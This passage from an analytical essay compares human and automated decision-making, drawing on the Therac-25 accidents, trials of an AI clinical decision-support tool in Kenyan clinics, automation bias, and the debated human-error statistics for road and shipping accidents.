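Designers' errors may do less harm because designers do not have to decide in the second after a child steps into the road, and colleagues can check their work before anyone relies on it. Advocates add that one correction can repair every machine. That advantage did not help the patients treated with AECL's machines for ten months, because the company did not accept that its software was at fault. After the second overdose it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and told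 hospitals that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim to explain why they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed strange burns.

In January 1987, a different coding error exposed another patient in Yakima to an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL had already designed changes that one of its managers said would have prevented the overdose, but it had not yet installed them. The final changes included a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

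The Therac-25 is weaker evidence against replacing people than its fame suggests. Its software mainly replaced electrical and mechanical safety devices, not a human operator. The closest comparison, with the Therac-20, supports keeping an independent safeguard whether a person or a computer is in charge. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

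The best answer to the worry about hidden errors is to count total harm. A crash rate includes crashes caused by the mistakes of programmers, technicians and remote assistants, so Waymo's reported 94 percent reduction in serious crashes, if correct, already reflects those mistakes. But such counts are little help in estimating the risk of rare failures until they cover a great deal of use. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose. When nothing has gone wrong in 500 cases, the upper limit on the risk, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 in 500, so on that record alone the clinic could not have ruled out an overdose for about one patient in 170.

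## The case for people and machines checking each other

Independent circuits kept the Therac-20's coding error from injuring anyone. People who want humans and machines to check each other would apply the same kind of safeguard to decisions. They argue that adding a second judge with different weaknesses prevents more harm than replacing one judge with another, because with two, an accident happens only if both miss the same thing.

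Njeri is a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, much as a nurse practitioner does. While examining an infant, she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. According to Michigan Public (2026), she credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her to recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and "that child would have just gone home." The tool also depended on her to examine the child.

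### Two judges with different weaknesses

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes the general case for mutual checking in reply to a study of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. The study concluded that the models were unsafe to use because they did not exceed 70 percent accuracy. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. An assistant that catches two out of three hazards can still be useful when a person is also checking for them.

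In one of Radpour's examples, a person detects 80 percent of hazards and an AI detects 60 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the AI misses 40 percent of the hazards that the person misses, so together they miss 8 percent of all hazards. Adding the AI cuts missed hazards from 20 percent to 8 percent, even though it detects fewer than the person does. Replacing the person with the AI would double missed hazards to 40 percent. The gain from adding an AI is larger when the person is tired. A night-shift worker who detects only half the hazards would miss 15 percent instead of 50 percent when working with an AI that detects 70 percent.

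### How shared errors weaken the check

The 8 percent figure depends on the errors being unrelated. The general formula is:

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here p and q are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero when they are unrelated. The first term is the rate at which unrelated errors coincide by chance. The second term is the extra overlap when both judges tend to get the same cases wrong. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, both judges are wrong in 8 percent of cases at ρ = 0 and about 14 percent at ρ = 0.3.

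| | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48% | 54% |
| Only the person right | 32% | 26% |
| Only the AI right | 12% | 6% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 14% |

A correlation of 0.3 therefore halves the number of the person's errors that the AI can correct. At about 0.61, it can correct none of them, because it misses everything the person misses. If the two tend to fail on different cases, the correlation is negative and both fail together in less than 8 percent of cases.

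Errors can coincide for ordinary reasons. A blurred scan is hard for both a doctor and a program to read, and both may rely on the same incomplete notes. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, but calculates every example as if no errors were correlated.

There is some evidence that doctors and language models fail on different cases. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study that used more than 2,000 written cases, 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, and five language models. Groups that mixed doctors and models were the most accurate. When the models failed, a doctor often knew the answer, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. But the researchers combined the answers, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust a model's answer.

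### Who prevails when they disagree

The formula counts a case as a success whenever at least one judge is right, which assumes that people will act on the correct judgment. That assumption is fairly reasonable for spotting hazards, because a person can check where the AI points. It is less reasonable for a diagnosis, where the doctor may have two plausible answers and no quick way to tell which is correct.

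Suppose the person makes the final decision, rejects good advice in a share a of the cases where only the AI is right, and accepts bad advice in a share b of the cases where only the person was right. With unrelated errors, the final error rate in percent is:

8 + 12a + 32b

If the person settles every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, the error rate is 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for the person alone. The AI contradicts a correct person almost three times as often as it corrects a mistaken one, so even someone who accepts all of its good advice gains nothing if they also accept 37.5 percent of its bad advice.

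Letting either the person or the machine stop the work is a simple way to protect against missed hazards, but it increases false alarms. If each independently raises a false alarm in 5 percent of safe cases, the work stops needlessly in nearly 10 percent of them. Radpour regards false alarms as friction and missed hazards as the real danger. That is reasonable in a laboratory where a second look takes a minute, but people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones.

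### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Radpour's main clinical evidence is a fall in diagnostic error from 22 to 12 percent after doctors began using AI. Radpour attributes this figure to prospective cohort studies, which follow people forward in time, and cites a review-style article on human–AI teaming. The paper does not give the number of patients, the disease or the comparison group, so the figure is weak evidence for the view.

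Researchers have published much more about AI Consult, the tool that Njeri uses. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads each part of the patient's record as the clinician finishes it. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it.

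*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (in about 29 percent of visits, compared with 35 percent without it) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (about 49 percent, compared with 57 percent). These gains are worthwhile but far smaller than in Radpour's example, where the AI eliminates 60 percent of the person's errors.

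Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. The panel saw only written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Pairs of doctors who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the panel. Penda phoned patients eight days later. Among those it reached, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

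At first, many clinicians did not act on the alerts. The tool also ran in the background for clinicians who could not see them, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among the rest. Treatment errors were 4 percent less common in the group with alerts during the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13 percent less common afterwards.

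Staff filed seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three cases, the tool had flagged the danger, but the clinician did not see the warning or did not act on it. One of these warnings concerned an infant with a fever and low oxygen, who died. The clinician may never have seen it, because the software did not display red alerts reliably in those first weeks. In another three cases, the clinician and the tool both missed the problem, which in one case was a drug unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last case, the tool could not have helped because the visit or its record was incomplete. Seven cases are too few to estimate rates, but the formula would count the three cases with unheeded warnings as successes because the tool was right.

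In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had the AI tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but its range of uncertainty ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

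The trial also tested the assumption that when the clinician and the tool disagree, whichever is right prevails. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the clinician's decision about the advice was justified in only 28 percent of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, so these figures are probably closer to what most clinics would see.

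### When doctors follow bad advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, can turn a doctor's correct judgement into a wrong one. This makes it more dangerous than ignoring good advice, which leaves the doctor's decision no worse than it would have been without the machine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI could consult a language model on six written cases. For one group, the model's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the group given unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course reduced the bias.

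In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Wrong suggestions may have a smaller effect in a hospital, because real tools make far fewer mistakes and no patient's care depended on the answers in the experiment.

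An AI that flags nothing can also mislead people. Of the cancers that an AI had missed, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71 percent when working unaided, but only 39 percent when using the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. At Penda, the panel of doctors found diagnostic errors in about a fifth of visits where the tool's last rating of the diagnosis was green, so clinicians could not safely assume that a green rating meant the diagnosis was right.

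Sánchez also describes a trial in which doctors gained little from using a model that outscored them. Fifty doctors, half of them using GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why the model helped so little. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may not have known what to ask.

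In another experiment, doctors did about equally badly whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a machine or to a human expert. A second human judge may therefore mislead the first in much the same way as a machine.

### Loss of skill

People who come to depend on a machine may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance was partly responsible (Fortune, 2025). But the study had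 no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI software. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of patients before, 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent afterwards. The figures for experienced doctors hardly changed (28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent).

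Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Reliance on the software may be a habit that fades once doctors stop using it. The Norwegian evidence is weaker for less experienced doctors, some of whom performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

Even a real loss of skill doesn't necessarily mean more harm overall. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of about 14 points. At a clinic with both that gain and the Polish loss of 6 points, doctors would detect adenomas in more patients overall if they used the software in more than about 30 percent of colonoscopies, though the patients they examined without it would still be worse off. If experienced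 doctors gain nothing from the software, as in Norway, it can't make up for a loss of skill.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long becomes more important as machines improve. Suppose a program makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and a person checks 50 decisions a day. The person will see a mistake about once every four working weeks. All the other checks confirm that the program was right, so it is natural to look less closely. The Google employee who fell asleep on the highway was supervising a car that usually drove well, and so was the test driver who was looking away from the road before an Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

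Inattention of this kind makes the errors correlated, because the person now misses more of the machine's errors. If a machine errs in 2 percent of cases and an alert person would catch 80 percent of its errors, 0.4 percent of cases still go wrong. If the person has become complacent and catches only 20 percent, 1.6 percent go wrong. That is still better than having no checker, provided the person rarely overrules the machine when it is right. The danger is that a company counts on an alert person and puts into service a machine it would not have trusted alone.

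Reading the machine's answer first also narrows what people look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers engineers who list the ways a product such as a care robot could hurt someone. When an AI drafts the list, the engineer tends to check its items, a limited task with visible progress, instead of searching for missing ones, which has no clear end. Engineers may also doubt a hazard if the AI left it out, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the review. Pedersen and colleagues mention a similar effect in colonoscopy, where one study found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on.

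### Keeping the two judgements separate

One remedy is for the person to reach a judgement before seeing the machine's. In Siddique's mathematical model, an engineer alone finds 85 percent of hazards and an AI alone finds 65 percent. Together they find 68 percent when the AI drafts the list and the engineer reviews it, 90 percent when the engineer goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, and 88 percent when people and AI work independently and merge their lists.

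Siddique chose the inputs for illustration rather than measuring them. The 88 percent also assumes three engineers. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84 percent, less than that engineer finds alone, which is impossible if merging the lists only adds hazards. The 90 percent assumes that the engineer never drops a correct finding after seeing the AI's answer. The figures therefore don't show how large the benefit is, but the reason for expecting one is sound, because people cannot copy a mistake they have not yet seen. If they record their first answer, their employer can also find out how often they later change a right answer to a wrong one.

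A second remedy is to interrupt people only when the machine's answer differs from theirs in a way that matters. They then settle a specific question instead of approving a long series of correct answers. AI Consult combines both remedies, since clinicians enter their own diagnosis first and see a pop-up only when there is a serious concern.

Penda needed several attempts to get this right. An earlier version waited for clinicians to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

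People may also learn from this arrangement. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw the alerts, and hardly changed among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts may have become better at their work, or they may have learned to write notes that avoided a red response. Nobody tested them without the tool, so we can't tell which. Sánchez proposes that hospitals consider auditing clinicians' unaided work and tracking how often they override the AI.

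Alerts on disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that both judges make, so someone still has to check a sample of the cases in which they agree. Better models also raise the question of who should make the final decision. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which doctors used in these trials, are far behind the models of late 2026. Suppose an AI errs in 2 percent of cases, a person errs in 20 percent and their errors are unrelated. The AI will be right and the person wrong in 19.6 percent of cases. If the person makes the final decision and wrongly overrules the AI in more than about 8 percent of those cases, the pair will make more errors than the AI would by itself. The clinicians in the Kenyan trial completely disregarded 23 percent of red alerts. With a machine that accurate, a human check helps only if there is a better way to settle disagreements than letting the person decide, such as another test or,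 as with Njeri's patient, a specialist.

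## What human-error figures measure and what automation could prevent

Advocates of driverless cars most often quote a human-error figure of 94 percent, which comes from a survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007. It measures something narrower than most people who quote it think, and it cannot show how many crashes automation would prevent. Researchers have since tried to estimate that number more directly for cars and ships.

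### How the survey worked

In 2005, Congress authorised the survey that NHTSA reported in *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). At the time, the last American study to send researchers to crash scenes to find out what led to the crashes was almost 30 years old and covered only one small part of the country. NHTSA selected areas across the country, then times of day and days of the week. During those hours, researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and drove to one crash after another until they found one that qualified. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, dispatchers had sent an ambulance, the police were still there, and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing.

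About 5,470 crashes met these conditions. NHTSA weighted each by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a crash with a 1-in-400 chance of being selected counted as 400 crashes. With these weights, the sample represents about 2.19 million crashes nationwide.

Many of the crashes in the survey were fairly mild, although officials later described the results as applying to "serious crashes". About 70 percent of the drivers had no injury or only a possible one, and 0.8 percent died. The survey also left out crashes in the hours after midnight, so it probably missed many drunk and sleepy drivers.

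### How researchers assigned the critical reason

The researchers treated each crash as a chain of events and looked for the critical event, such as a car leaving the road or turning across another car's path, after which a driver with reasonable skill could no longer avoid the collision. They then recorded the critical reason for that event, normally only one per crash and often the last failure in the chain. They also listed other conditions, such as rain or worn tyres, but did not judge whether these had contributed.

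NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) is the source of the famous percentages. It assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment, such as ice or glare, in 2 percent. The critical reason was unknown in the remaining 2 percent. The crashes assigned to drivers divide as follows.

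| Type of driver error | Examples | Share of crashes assigned to drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Distraction, failing to look properly | 41% |
| Decision | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap | 33% |
| Performance | Overcorrecting, steering badly | 11% |
| Non-performance | Falling asleep, having a heart attack | 7% |
| Other | | 8% |

NHTSA conceded in 2008 that choosing a single reason "can be subjective", and one of its examples shows why. A woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in heavy rain, on a curve where the highway narrowed from four lanes to three. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The truck slid, hit a concrete barrier and then struck the minivan. NHTSA used this crash to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the researcher had assigned the critical reason to the driver, for going too fast for the conditions.

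*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a similar crash from the same survey. A Toyota with no tread on its rear tyres was travelling near the speed limit on a wet downhill curve when it ran into standing water, spun round and hit a utility pole. The researcher assigned the critical reason to the tyres and listed excessive speed as an associated factor. Both decisions are defensible, because the pickup driver was overtaking and the Toyota's tyres were worse. But both drivers were going too fast in the rain on worn tyres, and only the pickup crash counted towards the 94 percent.

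Looking for the last failure also makes drivers the most likely answer, because a driver makes decisions until moments before the impact, while the engineer who laid out the junction finished years earlier. The researchers assigned the critical reason to road design in only three of the crashes they investigated, but they listed at least one problem with the road for about 16 percent of the vehicles, most often a wet or slippery surface.

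The 2 percent figure for vehicles is even less reliable. Researchers relied mainly on what they could see from outside the vehicles, without inspecting them in detail, so they could easily have missed internal faults. Someone nevertheless sent the NHTSA summary to Maine state legislators as evidence against vehicle safety inspections.

NHTSA had warned against this kind of reading, writing in the summary that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault.

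### How officials used the figure

NHTSA soon ignored its own warning. In July 2017 one of its officials, Jack Danielson, told a House committee that "over 90 percent of serious crashes are due to human choice and error", the news site Streetsblog reported. On its website, the agency attributed automated vehicles' potential to save lives to "one critical and tragic fact", that human error led to 94 percent of serious crashes. Vice quoted that passage in an article that called the statistic made up, which goes too far because the researchers did assign 94 percent of the critical reasons to drivers. But NHTSA was wrong to present the last failure in a chain as the cause of the crash.

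In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, publicly asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that the department and state agencies had often quoted it when promoting automated vehicles. Homendy argued that it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety. In an interview for Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she said others should also answer for crashes, including planners, designers and regulators. She objected in particular to developers who said their cars would simply fix human error. NHTSA removed the figure from its website within days of her first remarks.

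Homendy did not offer a better number, and the NTSB had made similar claims itself. Before she became chair, it told the Senate that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error" and that automated vehicles could reduce them significantly. Green's *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations in which the board attributed 26 of the accidents to a person.

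Her objection is strong against anyone who uses the figure to blame drivers, but weaker against advocates of automation, who don't need to show that drivers are at fault. In the older American study, from 1979, the drivers' share was 92.6 percent. David Shinar, who worked on it, later explained that the team had looked at whether different behaviour would have prevented the accident. Advocates can argue that a machine would provide that behaviour.

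That reply is reasonable, but 94 percent is still not an estimate of what machines could prevent. A machine might repeat many of the drivers' mistakes and avoid some of the crashes that the researchers didn't attribute to drivers. In one crash they attributed to the road, a driver went through a stop sign completely hidden by leaves and branches. A car with an accurate stored map of stop signs could have stopped.

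### The 80 percent figure in shipping

In 1976, a British research board attributed 80 percent of accidents at sea to human error, and people have repeated that number, or one close to it, ever since. *Searching for the origins of the myth* (Wróbel, 2021) set out to trace the claim and, as its title indicates, treats it as a myth.

The human-error figure is hard to trust partly because it changes with what people count. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub attributes 67.1 percent of accident factors to human action, or more than 81 percent when it includes the human-related part of other categories, such as equipment failure. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU) studied NTSB reports on ship accidents from 1975 to 2017 and arrived at 75 percent, but only after adding errors by other people to errors by the crew.

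Taking the crew off a ship does not prevent a port worker from stowing the cargo badly or a designer from putting a pipe in the wrong place. A human-error figure that includes such errors overstates what removing the crew could prevent.

Other counts range even more widely. Human error contributed to 62 percent of the accidents in one collection of insurance claims and to 96 of 100 accidents in a Dutch study. Marine insurers attributed about half of ship losses between 2012 and 2016 to the weather, but their list of causes had no category for human error. If a captain sails into a storm and the ship sinks, one analyst may record the cause as weather and another as human error.

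Such figures still circulate across many industries. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 50 to 90 percent and repeats the 94 percent figure for roads. But Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, like the critics, distrust "human error" as a conclusion about what caused an accident.

### A share is not a rate

Even if investigators agreed on what to count, they would have only a share. Comparing people with machines requires a rate.

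share = accidents attributed to people ÷ all accidents

rate = all accidents ÷ miles, voyages or emergencies

The share of crashes attributed to human error can rise while travel becomes safer. Suppose a country has 100 crashes, 80 caused by drivers' errors and 20 by mechanical faults. If better brakes and tyres reduce the crashes from mechanical faults to 5, the total falls to 85, but the drivers' share rises from 80 to 94 percent even though they drive no worse.

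The American survey also gives a rough rate. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year at the time, so researchers would have assigned a critical reason to a driver about once every 3.7 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 300 years to cover that distance. This is crude because the mileage includes lorries and driving after midnight, and many milder crashes never qualified for the survey. But it shows that drivers can account for 94 percent of such crashes and still have very few of them. A machine has to improve on the rate, and the 94 percent figure doesn't show how difficult that is.

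The difference matters most in work where people often rescue a situation that has already gone wrong. Leveson cites a US Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies. Crews recovered from 659 of them, about 97 percent, and the study recorded only ten pilot errors. Counting only the errors can be misleading, since there were about 66 recoveries for each one. These figures are decades old and come from military flying, and they don't show how many of the emergencies a machine could have handled.

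Suppose crews in some industry face 1,000 emergencies and recover from 97 percent of them. The other 30 end in accidents. Because the crew had the last chance to prevent each accident, investigators may well attribute nearly all of them to human error. If a machine takes over and recovers from 95 percent of the same emergencies, 50 end in accidents. Operator error disappears from the statistics because there is no crew to make one, but accidents rise by two thirds.

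An advocate of automation can answer that crews create some of the emergencies they face. The number of accidents depends on both how many emergencies arise and how often someone or something recovers from them:

accidents = emergencies × (1 − recovery rate)

| | Emergencies | Recovery rate | Accidents | Share labelled operator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 1,000 | 97% | 30 | Nearly all |
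| Machine facing the same emergencies | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | None |
| Machine that creates fewer emergencies | 500 | 95% | 25 | None |

If the machine recovers from 95 percent of its emergencies, it is safer than the crew when it faces fewer than 600 emergencies for every 1,000 the crew would have faced. A machine that is worse at recovery can therefore still reduce accidents, but nobody can tell whether it will from the share of past accidents that investigators attributed to people.

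Such a share leaves out accidents that people prevented, as in a near miss in Scandinavia in 1991. A tanker carrying 20,000 tonnes of gas oil was about to pass a ferry with almost 1,000 people on board. As the tanker's captain steered to starboard round a bend, the rudder turned the other way and the ship swung towards the ferry, a few hundred metres ahead. The captain reversed the engine and radioed a warning. The ferry turned in a full circle, and the ships passed 20 to 30 metres apart. Investigators calculated that a collision would have been unavoidable if the ferry had reacted 30 to 60 seconds later.

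### How many crashes could driverless cars prevent?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, re-examined the survey's files to see which crashes a driverless car might avoid. Its study, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020), sorted the driver-related factors into five categories and allowed a crash to have several contributing factors rather than one critical reason.

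| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, noticing a hazard too late | 23% involved only this category |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |

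The shares for planning, execution and prediction overlap, and they leave out crashes with an incapacitated driver.

Mueller and colleagues considered what would happen if every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that such vehicles would detect hazards better than people do and would remove the risk of a drunk, ill or sleeping driver. On that basis, automation would prevent about a third of crashes, made up of the 23 percent that involved only perception errors and the 10 percent that involved incapacitation. Even this would require sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. The other two thirds include some crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as those that follow a blowout.

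IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) estimates that automated cars might prevent only about a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". The estimate depends on that condition, so it is not a forecast. A car with perfect perception would still have speed-related crashes if it were programmed to drive as fast as an impatient person.

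Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities, gave the industry's reply the same day. PAVE (2020) objected that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It attributed 38 percent of crashes to such behaviour, added the 34 percent from the IIHS study, and concluded that driverless cars would prevent 72 percent. In a longer response, quoted in Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, the coalition also claimed that driverless cars have a "huge advantage" over people in execution, which could raise the figure further. It dismissed the IIHS's example of poor prediction and execution, the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, as an outlier.

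PAVE is right that a third is too low for cars that drive cautiously, but its 72 percent is probably too high for the changes it names. The 38 percent is the sum of crashes involving speeding (23 percent) and illegal manoeuvres (15 percent), and some crashes may have involved both. A crash that involved speeding could still have happened at the speed limit, especially if the driver also misjudged a gap. Programming a car to obey the law doesn't guarantee that it will. Waymo's cars, for example, passed stopped school buses in Austin.

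Obeying the law may not be enough either. Mueller considers it only "a starting point", because cars must also drive defensively and adapt to conditions. The Waymo car in Santa Monica was below the speed limit when it hit the girl, but regulators still asked whether it had been cautious enough near a school. A company whose cars slow down more often will have longer journeys and perhaps fewer customers. PAVE said that letting passengers trade safety for speed was inconsistent with how its members design cars, whereas Mueller and colleagues wanted designers and regulators to make sure that passengers could not. Both groups used the same crashes, so much of their disagreement is about how companies will behave.

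Templeton's *IIHS is wrong in claim that only 1/3rd of crashes can be prevented* (2020) argues for studying overall risk instead of individual incidents. This avoids guessing how a machine would have handled each old crash, but it requires a record of machines in use, which hardly existed in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) still found no consensus on how to evaluate the safety benefits of automated vehicles.

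Both estimates count crashes, not the harm they cause. The 34 percent from Mueller and colleagues is a share of all crashes, most of which killed nobody, although PAVE described it as a share of road deaths. Crashes that involve drunk drivers account for close to a third of American road deaths, whereas incapacitation of every kind accounted for 10 percent of crashes in the survey. Driverless cars that eliminated drunk driving could therefore prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

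Both estimates are also based on crashes that happened, so they don't measure how often a machine would fail to prevent a crash that a driver now prevents.

### A hundred ship accidents without a crew

*Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation safety* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2017) came closer to including what people prevent. It used reports on 100 shipping accidents to assess whether each accident would have been more or less likely with no crew on board and, if it had still happened, whether the consequences would have been better or worse.

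They imagined a ship that sails itself on the open sea and calls an operator on shore when it detects a situation it cannot handle. To answer the question about likelihood, they sorted each accident's causes into 21 categories and judged whether each category would become more or less likely on such a ship. For example, they expected equipment faults to become more likely without anyone on board to maintain the machinery, and bad route planning to become less likely because computers and staff on shore could check the plan.

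| Type of accident | Number | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Nearly all the expected gain from removing the crew is in groundings and collisions, many of which happened because officers were distracted or kept a poor lookout. In the other accidents, removing the crew would more often have raised the risk than lowered it.

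Groundings and collisions make up 52 percent of accidents in the sample, compared with 73 percent in shipping worldwide. If the proportions in the table held for the worldwide mix of accidents, about 60 percent of accidents would be less likely without a crew and 12 percent more likely. This adjustment favours unmanned ships, but it is rough because many accidents worldwide happen in harbours and narrow channels, where the study assumed people would usually be in control.

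The results on consequences were less encouraging. Wróbel and colleagues judged that 16 of the 24 fires and explosions would have done more damage to the ship and cargo without a crew. In July 2010, a container of chemicals exploded on the *Charlotte Maersk*, three hours into a voyage from Malaysia to Oman. The crew ran hoses to places the ship's fixed firefighting equipment could not reach, cooled the surrounding containers and opened some to put out fires inside. With help from other ships and a firefighting aircraft, they brought the fire under control after 24 hours. The ship lost about 160 containers, and one crew member had breathing problems. The crew had followed the rules for stowing the chemicals, so an unmanned ship would have been just as likely to catch fire, but it would have had no crew on board to fight the fire.

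Six of the nine floods would also have done more damage without a crew. In some, crew members found water that every sensor had missed.

Removing the crew can save many lives even if it prevents no errors, because an unmanned ship can sink without drowning a crew. The 100 accidents killed 63 people, including some rescuers. Wróbel and colleagues consider this protection the greatest advantage of unmanned ships. It applies only partly to driverless taxis and airliners, which still carry passengers. Even at sea, an unmanned ship that collides with a ferry may be unable to pick up survivors.

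The results are judgements about ships that did not yet exist. Wróbel and colleagues assumed that the control system would properly handle most conditions in normal operation, an assumption they call somewhat idealistic. They rated 10 percent of their answers as highly uncertain and 60 percent as moderately uncertain. An accident rated "less likely" could become slightly rarer or almost disappear, so the 47 percent is not a predicted fall in accidents. Wróbel and colleagues also point out that some human error would move to operators in a control centre on shore.

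Above all, they could not count the accidents that crews had prevented altogether, because the publicly available data covered only cases in which prevention had failed.

### Filling in the harm equation

The three terms of the harm equation come from a diagram of accidents involving ships like these. They are the accidents that automation would prevent, the accidents that crews now prevent, and the accidents that the technology would cause. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

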